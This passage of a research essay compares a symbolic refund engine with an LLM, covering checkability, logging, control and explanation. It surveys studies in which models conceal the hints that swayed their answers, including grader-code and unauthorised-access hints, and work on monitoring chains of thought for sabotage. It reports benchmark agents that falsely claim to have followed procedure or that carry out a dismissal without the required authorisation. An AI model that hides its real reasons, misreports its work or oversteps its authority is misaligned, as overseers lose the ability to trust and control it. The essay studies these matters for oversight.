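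At a line a minute, the compact version would take about 158 working days to read. That is arguably a "reasonable time", at least for a determined specialist, but no mathematician had read it through when it came out. By the end of November, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Rubinstein had set out the core argument in 15 steps, and others had produced expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, with extensive AI assistance and no full independent review by humans. On December 2, the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page note on the central mechanism, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes.

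### Checking and understanding

For those first days, mathematicians could check the proof but could not understand it. A text is checkable if a trusted procedure can establish that every step obeys the rules. It is understandable if a person can grasp how the steps produce the result well enough to explain why it comes out as it does. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, as saying that the proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understood it yet.

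In an interview given before the announcement and summarised in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, Litt said that readers might not understand a checked proof because it was poorly explained or because it was too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime. The rapid shortening suggests that poor explanation was much of the problem with Alpöge's files. Similarly, after OpenAI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in a 49-page paper in October, it took only weeks for the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł to say he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. But mathematicians still have no conceptually clear proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, an example Terence Tao gave in the same set of interviews as Litt. Computers helped to prove that theorem by working through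 a vast number of cases.

Sun's argument requires people to understand how a system works, but a certificate from a checker shows only that the system followed its rules. In mathematics this is often enough to be useful, because people most want to be sure of the theorem, which is short. Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib before Alpöge used it, so they could trust the result without reading millions of lines. A refund policy has no short theorem separate from its rules. The airline and the official want to see those rules, so they have to read them even if a checker has certified the system.

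Symbolic modules can still be checked at any size, which is an advantage over an LLM. A checker can verify whether a line of Lean follows from earlier lines. A multiplication inside an LLM can be arithmetically correct, but no rule of refund policy applies to it, so a checker can't test it against the policy. This advantage concerns correctness, however, and Sun has already granted that an LLM might be correct.

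Symbolic form does help with understanding, but indirectly. When Sernau's team cut the proof to less than a hundredth of its length, the checkers could confirm that the short version proved the same theorems. People can keep rewriting a symbolic text until they understand it, and be certain at each stage that they have not changed what it establishes. Researchers who replace part of a dense LLM with something more readable get only a close match to the original, and the difference between the two may be what the official was looking for.

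So the premise holds for symbolic modules that are small or that somebody has organised for readers. The refund engine qualifies because people wrote R1 to R3 for staff to follow. Suppose the airline had asked an LLM to work out the rules from past decisions, and it had returned 200,000 rules without comments. A checker could confirm that every refund obeyed those rules, but the airline still couldn't tell Ana what its refund policy was.

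## Trackability: following a single decision

An official who understands the refund policy may still want to know what happened in Ana's case. This is a question of trackability, a term that Sun does not define and that could plausibly mean several things.

### What the word could mean

Trackability might mean that a system records the steps in a single run, such as the facts it read and the conditions it tested. It might also mean provenance, which is being able to find out where the knowledge behind a decision came from. For R1, the source would be the document containing the rule and the manager who approved it.

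Philosophers use the similar words "tracking" and "tracing" to mean something else. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose them as two conditions for keeping systems such as autonomous weapons under human control. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which knowing something depends on what a person would believe if the facts were different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because it was tracking the snow that most of the wolves stood in, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

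The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a record. The tracking condition depends on how a system would behave in a range of situations, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly accept that probabilistic machine learning could meet it. If the airline's engine and its LLM gave the same answer in every possible case, they would track the airline's reasons equally well, so tracking would give Sun no reason to prefer the engine. The airline could try to meet the tracing condition by training a manager and making her answerable for whichever system it used. Sun also lists controllability separately, so reading trackability as part of control would make his list repetitive.

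Step records and provenance fit his argument better. Both concern a particular output, and two systems with identical answers can differ in both.

### The engine's log

Suppose Ana writes on 4 June to cancel a flight on 14 June. The LLM extracts three facts from her email, and the engine logs what it does with them:

```
case 4471    4 June, refund policy version 3
read         days = 10            from email
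read         fare = standard      from email
read         certificate = no     from email
test R1      days >= 14           false
test R2      certificate = yes    false
fire R3      otherwise            REFUSE
source       conditions of carriage, section 9
```

An auditor first compares the three facts with the email, where she would notice if the LLM had missed a doctor's letter. She then loads version 3 of the policy, because the airline may have changed the 14-day limit since June, and runs the engine again on the same facts. The engine makes no random choices, so it has to repeat the same tests and produce the same refusal. If it doesn't, somebody has altered the log, the rules or the software.

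She can also change one fact at a time. With 14 days, R1 applies and Ana gets her money. With a certificate, R2 applies. With a basic fare, the engine still refuses, which the auditor could have guessed from the log because the engine never tested the fare. She now knows which facts would have changed the outcome, and that she has tried them all, because the engine read only three. Her conclusion applies to the airline's actual decision as long as the LLM passed on the engine's verdict rather than its own.

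The last line of the log gives the provenance. For the refund LLM, the airline could record which past decisions it used for training and when the training took place. But that record would cover the whole model and would not show the auditor which of those decisions contributed to the refusal of Ana's refund. The airline could instead put the written policy into the LLM's prompt and ask it to cite the rule it applied. The auditor would still need to know whether the LLM had relied on the rule it cited.

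### The record-keeping duty in European law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The stated aim is "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* adds that organisations using such systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

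As of December 2026, nobody has to comply yet. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems in the high-risk fields listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* names biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the listed fields. An airline's refunds probably fall outside them. A plain rule engine may not even count as an AI system, because the Act's definition, quoted on AI Act Documents' *Article 12* page, covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs.

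The duty is also weaker than what Ana's auditor wants. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These must log the period of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record. Among other things, the institute suggests identifying the datasets and the training run behind a model, which is provenance in the whole-model sense. A company could plausibly comply by storing every input and output of an LLM with a time stamp, but an auditor would still not know how the LLM got from an input to its output.

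### The chain of thought as a log

An LLM's closest equivalent to the engine's log is its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. In Ana's case, the chain of thought could contain nearly everything in the log, in better English.

Many researchers treat such text as showing how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought (CoT) and estimated that 244 of them also regarded it as a way to make models interpretable. The paper disputes this view on the grounds of *faithfulness*, which is how well the stated reasoning matches the process that produced the answer.

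Nobody can read that process directly, so researchers plant a cause and see whether the model admits to it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the steps. The model first answers a multiple-choice question on its own. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it, and a judge, usually another LLM, checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Then:

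faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The same test would work on the refund LLM. For a passenger who cancelled a standard fare 20 days ahead, a tester could add a line to the file saying that a supervisor would refuse the refund. If the LLM now refuses, and its logged reasoning discusses only dates and fares, the log is missing the line that changed the decision.

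The best-known study of this kind came from Anthropic in 2025. By Young's account, Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge, along with six types of hint. Some hints were social, such as the user's opinion or an earlier answer attributed to the model. Others leaked the answer through a file's metadata, code that appeared to grade the test, or a message about unauthorised access. One was visual, a black square beside the correct option in ten worked examples. When a hint changed the answer, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than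 2% of the time.

### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and somewhat more explicit hints. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. The kind of hint mattered more. Among changed answers, models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it involved unauthorised access, but only 53.9% when it cited an expert and 35.5% when it cited the model's own earlier answer. A supervisor's opinion in Ana's file resembles the expert hint.

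These percentages depend heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice the Anthropic figure, and a second scoring method raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on 30 models by Redwood Research, could not reproduce the original DeepSeek numbers either. When an older Claude model judged the transcripts, the result was close to Anthropic's. A newer Claude model rated the same transcripts far more faithful, and nobody has true labels to show which is right. The exact rates therefore deserve little trust, but every version of the test finds influences that the reasoning leaves out. In the Redwood study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mentioned them.

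The Redwood study also found that all 30 models were less faithful when the hint was correct, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap is to be expected, because a model that can reason its way to the right answer may not need the hint. The gap shrank to about 21 points when the researchers checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the hint at all. The remaining gap is a problem for auditors, because ordinary error checks miss correct decisions made on improper grounds.

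Ana would see only the final answer, which is less likely to mention the hint than the reasoning the airline would see. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found that models referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The airline may not get the full reasoning either, and a summary written by another model is a poor basis for an audit. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning and withholds the original, while some of Anthropic's newest models omit the reasoning by default.

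Mentioning a hint is also a low standard for faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) points out that a model can note a user's preference once and then endorse it without recording a decision to go along with it. Most hint studies would still count that chain of thought as faithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) counters that a chain of thought can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because no step-by-step narrative could contain everything a network computes. This is a reasonable defence of the chain as an account of reasoning, since an incomplete account can still be true, but not as a log. If the engine had read a fourth fact that decided the case, an auditor would call a log without it defective, however accurate the other lines were.

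### Why a full record of tokens is not a record of causes

Even if the airline stored every token the LLM read and wrote, the auditor would still face a problem that better storage can't solve.

The line "days >= 14, false" in the engine's log records the operation that blocked R1. The engine reaches R3 only when the earlier rules fail, so the lines appear in the order of the causes. An LLM's sentence "ten days is fewer than fourteen" is part of its output, rather than a record of how it decided. Every later token, including "refuse", depends on all of the preceding text, so the LLM can use Ana's email directly instead of relying on that sentence. A reader can't tell from the text how much the sentence contributed.

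Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured such contributions. They cut off a chain of thought after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. The importance of a step is then the change it makes:

importance = p(same answer | text including the step) − p(same answer | text before the step)

In a geometry problem, one model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The second remark uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, while the first left it unchanged, though the two look equally useful. LLM judges that read only the text did better than a simple baseline at finding the steps that mattered, but much worse than the data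 would have allowed.

A low score on this measure does not prove that a step did nothing, because the model may have been able to reach the same answer by another route. Every line of Ana's log would score zero, since the engine's answer is certain once it has its facts. Du and colleagues also worked mainly with small models and mathematics problems. Still, their results show that finding out which sentences steered an LLM requires experimenting on it, because reading the sentences is not enough.

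Other work suggests that the deciding influence can act before the text begins. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a planted hint. They were about as accurate as an LLM that read the entire chain of thought. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this might affect the text. Reasoning involves many small choices about what to consider next. Hidden information can bias those choices while each step remains plausible, so an auditor who searched the chain for logical mistakes would find none.

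### When the reasoning has to be written down

The hints in the Anthropic study were easy to use. A model given "the correct answer is A" can answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can't hide its reasoning as easily when it has to write out the steps to reach an answer.

The evaluation group METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues took effort to use, such as an email exchange in which the reader had to solve a riddle and add four. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed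 its steps nor mentioned the clue.

That result uses a relaxed standard. For example, METR imagines a clue reading "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and a model that claims it dreamt that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The chain passes because it shows the whole calculation, even though it gives a false account of where the calculation came from. An auditor needs both the steps and their true source. Under a stricter standard, which requires the chain to disclose that the model used the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

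Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran a similar comparison on eleven newer models. With simple hints, every model followed the hint more often than chance, and the rate of concealed hint-following exceeded the baseline by between 3 and 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With hints that required a calculation, concealed following was close to the baseline for most models, though the experiment could not rule out that some were simply unable to decode the harder hints. Models also differ in how much they can calculate without writing out the steps. Most needed to write out multiplications of large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 could do nearly as well without. Dhoot and colleagues found that models often wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have followed it silently, but they warn that this habit might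 disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

Models are also becoming able to do more without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.5, without writing out any reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year for six years, and the paper's median forecast is that it could pass seven minutes by 2028. Ana's case, at under a minute, is already well within the current horizon.

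### Where an imperfect trace is enough

Chains of thought are still useful for monitoring, which requires less of them than an audit does. METR also built a detector, an LLM that read the problem, the chain and the answer without seeing the clue, and judged whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those in which it hadn't. It did nearly as well with the easy clues, where the models were often unfaithful, so a chain can reveal that a model used a clue even when it doesn't say so. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) accordingly treats the link between a model's computation and its chain separately from the link between the chain and its monitor.

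A company trying to catch AI agents planning sabotage or fraud could reasonably use such a detector as one safeguard among several. Such plans take a lot of reasoning, so the model probably has to write much of it down. A few misses among thousands of runs may be tolerable if there are other safeguards, and staff can investigate false alarms. Developers looking for a bug can also use an imperfect chain, because they will test whatever they infer from it.

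Ana's claim has none of these features. The decision is short enough for an LLM to make without writing out its reasoning, and an improper influence on it could be as slight as a supervisor's remark. Ana also can't tell from a detection rate of 99.3% whether her case is among the exceptions. The auditor could treat the LLM's chain of thought as a lead, delete the suspect remark from the file and run the case again many times, but she would have to guess what to delete. She could vary each of the three facts the engine read in a minute. But the LLM read a whole email, and Ana's name, her tone or a spelling mistake might have made the difference.

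## Controllability: changing what a system does

Suppose the airline reads Ana's complaint, decides that 14 days' notice is too much to ask, and wants to refund anyone with a standard fare who cancels at least 7 days ahead. The system is controllable if the airline can make that change and know what else it has changed.

### Intervening in a system

ISO and IEC, which set international technical standards, define controllability as the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in an AI system's functioning (standard 22989, quoted in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an online collection of definitions). Their *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) adds that the system must be able to show its state to whoever controls it, and must accept and carry out their instructions.

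The refund LLM arguably meets both, since staff can read its decisions as it makes them and switch it off. The 2024 specification notes that controllability can be important for systems whose techniques don't allow full explanations or verifiable behaviour, so controllability is partly a remedy for opacity. Sun's complaint about ordinary LLMs therefore needs a stricter definition of controllability.

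Control can involve three separate abilities: stopping a system or overriding its decision, making a chosen change to its behaviour, and predicting what else that change will affect. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (standard 22989, 2022) defines controllability broadly enough to cover any kind of intervention, but the definition doesn't require anyone to foresee the results. The standard lists predictability as a separate property. The later specification comes closer to Sun's concern because it includes side effects in the cost of control.

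The ability to stop or override a system gives the airline little reason to prefer the engine. A supervisor can pay Ana by hand no matter which system refused her, and a small program between either system and the bank can block improper payments. The systems differ much more in the other two abilities.

### From 14 days to 7

In the engine, a programmer changes the notice required by R1 from 14 days to 7. Ana cancelled a standard fare ten days ahead, so R1 now applies and she gets a refund.

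The programmer can also work out who else the change affects. The engine gives refunds under these conditions:

- before: (days ≥ 14 and standard fare) or certificate
- after: (days ≥ 7 and standard fare) or certificate

A decision changes when a case meets the new condition but not the old one:

- changed: 7 ≤ days ≤ 13 and standard fare and no certificate

That leaves seven of the 1,464 possible combinations of facts, one for each number of days from 7 to 13. All seven change from "refuse" to "refund". Nobody loses a refund, because every case that met the old condition also meets the new one. If the airline runs both versions over last year's log, it can count the passengers in those seven combinations and add up what their refunds would have cost.

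The same comparison shows an effect the programmer may not have considered. Because the engine tries R1 before R2, a passenger with a standard fare and a medical certificate who cancels ten days ahead now gets her refund under R1 instead of R2. The amount is the same, but the log records a different rule. If the airline claims medical refunds back from an insurer, and its accounting software finds them by searching for R2, the airline will stop making some of those claims. Seven other combinations change in the same way, and a comparison of the old and new logs would list them all.

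To try to make the same change in its trained LLM, the airline could edit the weights directly, fine-tune the model, steer its internal activity, or write the new limit into its instructions.

### Editing the weights

Editing the weights is the closest counterpart to replacing the 14. Methods such as ROME treat certain transformer layers as a store of facts. They calculate a small change to the weights of one of these layers so that the model completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with a different team.

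Changing one fact can change others, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call ripple effects. If Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too, while his nationality stays the same. The researchers built several thousand edits, each with around 20 test questions about facts that should change or stay the same. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, three editing methods had average scores between 38% and 66% on models with up to 20 billion weights. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", did better, and on one model it beat the editing method ROME by 29 percentage points.

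More recent methods have not solved the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five methods on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Two were methods that Cohen and colleagues had already examined, and the other three were different ones. The researchers used two measures:

positive ripple rate = related facts that changed correctly ÷ related facts that should change

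negative ripple rate = facts lost ÷ facts that should stay

The averages were 62.5% and 64.7%. More than a third of the consequences failed to follow, and nearly two thirds of the neighbouring facts that should have survived were lost. These figures probably overstate the damage to a current LLM, because GPT-J is old and small, and Cohen and colleagues found that larger models handled ripple effects better.

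The refund limit may be harder to edit than a footballer's team, because the LLM learned the limit from decisions and may not store it as a fact. An edit could make the model complete "the notice period is" with "7 days" while it still refused refunds to passengers like Ana. Editing fails most often on the consequences of the edited information, such as her refund.

### Fine-tuning and its side effects

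The airline could instead relabel its past decisions about passengers who cancelled 7 to 13 days ahead and train the LLM further on them. This changes many weights slightly, and nobody chooses which ones. As with Steging and colleagues' welfare networks, a high score afterwards would not prove that the LLM now applies a limit of exactly 7 days.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on subjects far from the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

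Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that code was not essential. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct ones did not. After training on incorrect answers about car maintenance, the model recommended robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

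An airline that trains on correct refund decisions therefore has little reason to expect such a dramatic effect. But its records may contain wrongful refusals, and Wang and colleagues found that when they mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the proportion that were incorrect.

Models differ greatly in how far they shift. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with published weights on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested each result for eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions from the same field as the training data, and calculated:

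shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. The highest average was 0.565, for Ministral-3-14B, and the lowest were 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. Versions trained on harmless answers to the same prompts barely shifted. Qwen's average may be low partly because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Gemma's shift on deception was 0.425, far above its average, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the main side effect.

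Researchers dispute how robust these findings are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment in the insecure-code case. When Rao and colleagues controlled for response length, such rapid reversals largely disappeared.

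Side effects that depend on the data may at least be predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt inside the model before fine-tuning. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 pairs of model and dataset. This helps a developer decide what to test, but it describes only a tendency. The comparison of rules, by contrast, identified the seven combinations in which the decision changes and ruled out a change in all the others.

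### Steering

Steering changes an LLM's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers find a direction in the activations that corresponds to some trait, then add a multiple of it at a chosen layer as the model processes each token.

Steering can have large effects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features to make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and to bring misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a less complete recovery. Fine-tuning on risky financial data had raised Llama-3.3-70B's misaligned rate from 0 to 40.7%, and steering the model towards honesty lowered it only to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.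 The model's score on a separate honesty test rose to 79.4% and 74.6% respectively, well above its score of 56.3% before fine-tuning.

Removing a direction can also backfire. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment" direction from a model trained on insecure code. When they removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, the copy became more misaligned.

Steering seems best suited to broad traits such as honesty. To change the refund limit with it, someone would have to find a feature that represents 14 days in this policy and nothing else.

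### Writing the policy into the prompt

The strongest alternative to the engine is to give the LLM new instructions. The airline writes R1 to R3 into the LLM's prompt and replaces the 14 there. The weights stay the same, the edit takes seconds, and anyone can read it.

This now works well for short, clear rules. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined tests in which a model applies a written policy to a case. They gave three models, Haiku 5.5, GPT6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, 96 questions about tax owed, without tools. The official scoring program accepted only eight or nine answers from each model, but it deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly 26 million dollars. With the scoring corrected, the models got between 87 and 91 right, though an answer within about 10% of the true amount counted. All three models also gave the exact amount on all 69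 questions about how much of a couple's property creditors could legally take, and the airline's three rules are surely no harder to apply.

On the same 69 questions, Haiku's score fell from 69 to 50 when the researchers supplied partly worked solutions, some containing wrong amounts. A passenger who writes that she is cancelling "a good two weeks ahead", when the dates are ten days apart, might mislead an LLM in a similar way.

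Results for customer-service agents, which converse and take actions, are harder to reconcile. *PolicyBank* (2026) leaves out a widely used telecom test because pass rates on the test's leaderboard had already reached about 98%. Yet Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found in *PolicyGuide* that an agent running on GPT 5.4 completed only 19% of telecom tasks correctly in all four attempts. Requiring four successes in a row would lower a 98% pass rate only to about 92%, so the difference must come mostly from the models or the set-up. Kang and colleagues then turned each policy into an explicit map of permitted steps and added a verifier that checked the agent's position on the map after each user message. The telecom figure rose to 61%, and the average across telecom, retail and airline tasks rose from 42% to 62%.

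*PolicyBank* attributes some of the consistent errors leading models made in the airline and retail tasks to gaps in the written policy. A programmer putting the same policy into an engine would have to fill those gaps first, or the engine would fill them arbitrarily.

Agents still have difficulty following long policies. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) placed agents in simulated companies with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages and gave them ordinary office work. Each of the 65 tasks used its own altered version of a handbook, with different thresholds, deadlines or approval rules, so the benchmark tests almost exactly what the airline wants to do. An attempt passed only if the agent did everything the handbook required and nothing it prohibited. The best model in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of attempts, and most leading models stayed below 25%. Allowing one mistake per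 attempt roughly doubled the leaders' scores. The top score was 21.9% a month earlier, so it has probably risen again since July.

In one task, a patient's laboratory result was one day past a handbook's six-month limit, a rule much like the airline's. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file, although the date was in the file's name, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. In another task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal. GPT-5.5 looked for their authorisation, found none, and carried out the dismissal anyway because a vice president had asked for it by email. Panavas and colleagues conclude that, for now, companies should enforce hard limits with deterministic checks outside the model.

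Even when an LLM follows the new limit perfectly, the airline can't calculate what else the edit will do. The prompt is part of every input, so replacing the 14 could alter any decision, including one about a basic fare. The airline could run all 1,464 combinations in a fixed format before and after the change, but that would not cover every way passengers might word their emails.

The engine depends on an LLM to read those emails too, and the LLM will misread some of them. But the prompt that specifies which facts to extract doesn't contain the number 14, so changing R1 can't affect how the LLM reads a doctor's letter. As long as the system reports the engine's verdict, the edit changes no decisions outside the seven combinations the programmer worked out beforehand.

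### When the rules run into the thousands

That calculation was easy because the policy is tiny. A policy that depended on 40 yes-or-no facts would have more than a trillion possible cases. Software can often compare two sets of conditions without listing the cases, as the formulas for R1 did, but no known method does this quickly for every set of rules.

An exact list of changes also doesn't show whether the changes are right. Xiao and Cai found an error in a tax program that came with one of the benchmarks. The law allowed $2,000 for the taxpayer, Alice, and $2,000 for her dependent father, Bob. The program counted Bob twice and left out Alice, so it still reached the correct total of $4,000 and passed the benchmark's check. A programmer who removed the double counting would cut the total to $2,000 and make Alice's tax wrong. Comparing the two versions would flag her case, but somebody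 would still have to work out that the old answer had been right by accident.

Such interactions multiply as rules are added. Three rules make three pairs that might affect each other, and 5,000 rules make about 12.5 million. Most pairs don't interact, but anyone changing a rule has to know which ones do. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, ran into this problem with XCON, a rule-based program it used from the 1980s to work out which components a customer's order needed. As XCON grew to thousands of rules, it became hard to maintain, even though people had written the rules and could read any one of them.

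Even when a rule engine is very large, its maintainers can run past cases through the old and new versions and get an exact list of differences. But they can no longer tell beforehand which rule to change, or judge whether a long list of differences is what they wanted. Their position then starts to resemble that of a team testing an LLM, although the engine's results are repeatable.

A symbolic module therefore adds little to the airline's power to stop or override its system. It lets the airline make a chosen change far more dependably than fine-tuning, editing or steering does, but for a few clear rules a prompt now works about as well. The module's distinctive benefit is that the airline can predict what else will change. With three rules it can predict every effect, but with thousands, as in XCON, this benefit has lost much of its practical value. The point at which it fades depends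 on how the rules are organised, because a thousand rules that share few facts are easier to change safely than a hundred that all depend on one another.

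## Explainability: giving the true reason

Even a transparent engine and a complete log might leave Ana unsure why the airline refused her. An explanation picks out the reasons that matter to the person asking. The auditor wants the policy version and the result of every test. Ana mostly needs to know that she cancelled 10 days before departure, that her fare requires 14 days' notice, and that a medical certificate would have changed the answer.

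A reason has to accurately describe the process and make sense to the person asking. The log is accurate, but Ana may not know what "fire R3" means. If a clerk tells her that the airline refused because it had too little time to resell her seat, she will understand him, but his reason will be false because the engine never checked whether anyone could resell the seat.

### Reasons from the process and reasons added later

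A clerk can write a refusal letter from the engine's log, which records the steps that produced the refusal, but must construct a reason afterwards if the only source is the refund LLM's answer. One common method is to build a simpler model that imitates the LLM and take the reason from that model.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models people can read, instead of explaining a black-box model with a simpler copy of it. If the copy matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. Since it doesn't, some of its explanations must be wrong. If the copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person affected can't tell whether hers is.

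Even a copy that predicts every decision can give false reasons. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that predicted its scores using race and other factors, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model could reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never used it. Similarly, R1 to R3 might predict every decision the refund LLM makes even if the LLM doesn't use them to decide.

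Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong holds for explanations that come from a second model built to imitate one nobody can read. Her claim is too strong if it covers all explanations. For example, "You gave ten days' notice and needed 14" is true, even though it leaves out most of what the engine could do.

For structured data (facts with meaningful labels, such as age or number of past offences), Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped far more, because it exposed faults in the data. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of those entries, nearly three quarters of the forms will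 contain at least one error, and a defendant can check three facts much more easily than 130.

This only partly supports Sun. An algorithm learned Rudin's three rules from data, so her case is for readable models, whether or not a person wrote them. Her claim about accuracy is also strongest for structured data, and the airline example begins with an email, which is unstructured. She would also object to Sun's use of the explicit level to explain an LLM's results after the fact.

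### How Claude added 36 and 59

An LLM can also explain itself, without any copy, but its explanation can be false. The clearest evidence is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59.

The researchers computed an attribution graph for the sum. To find out what each addition feature responded to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated the feature.

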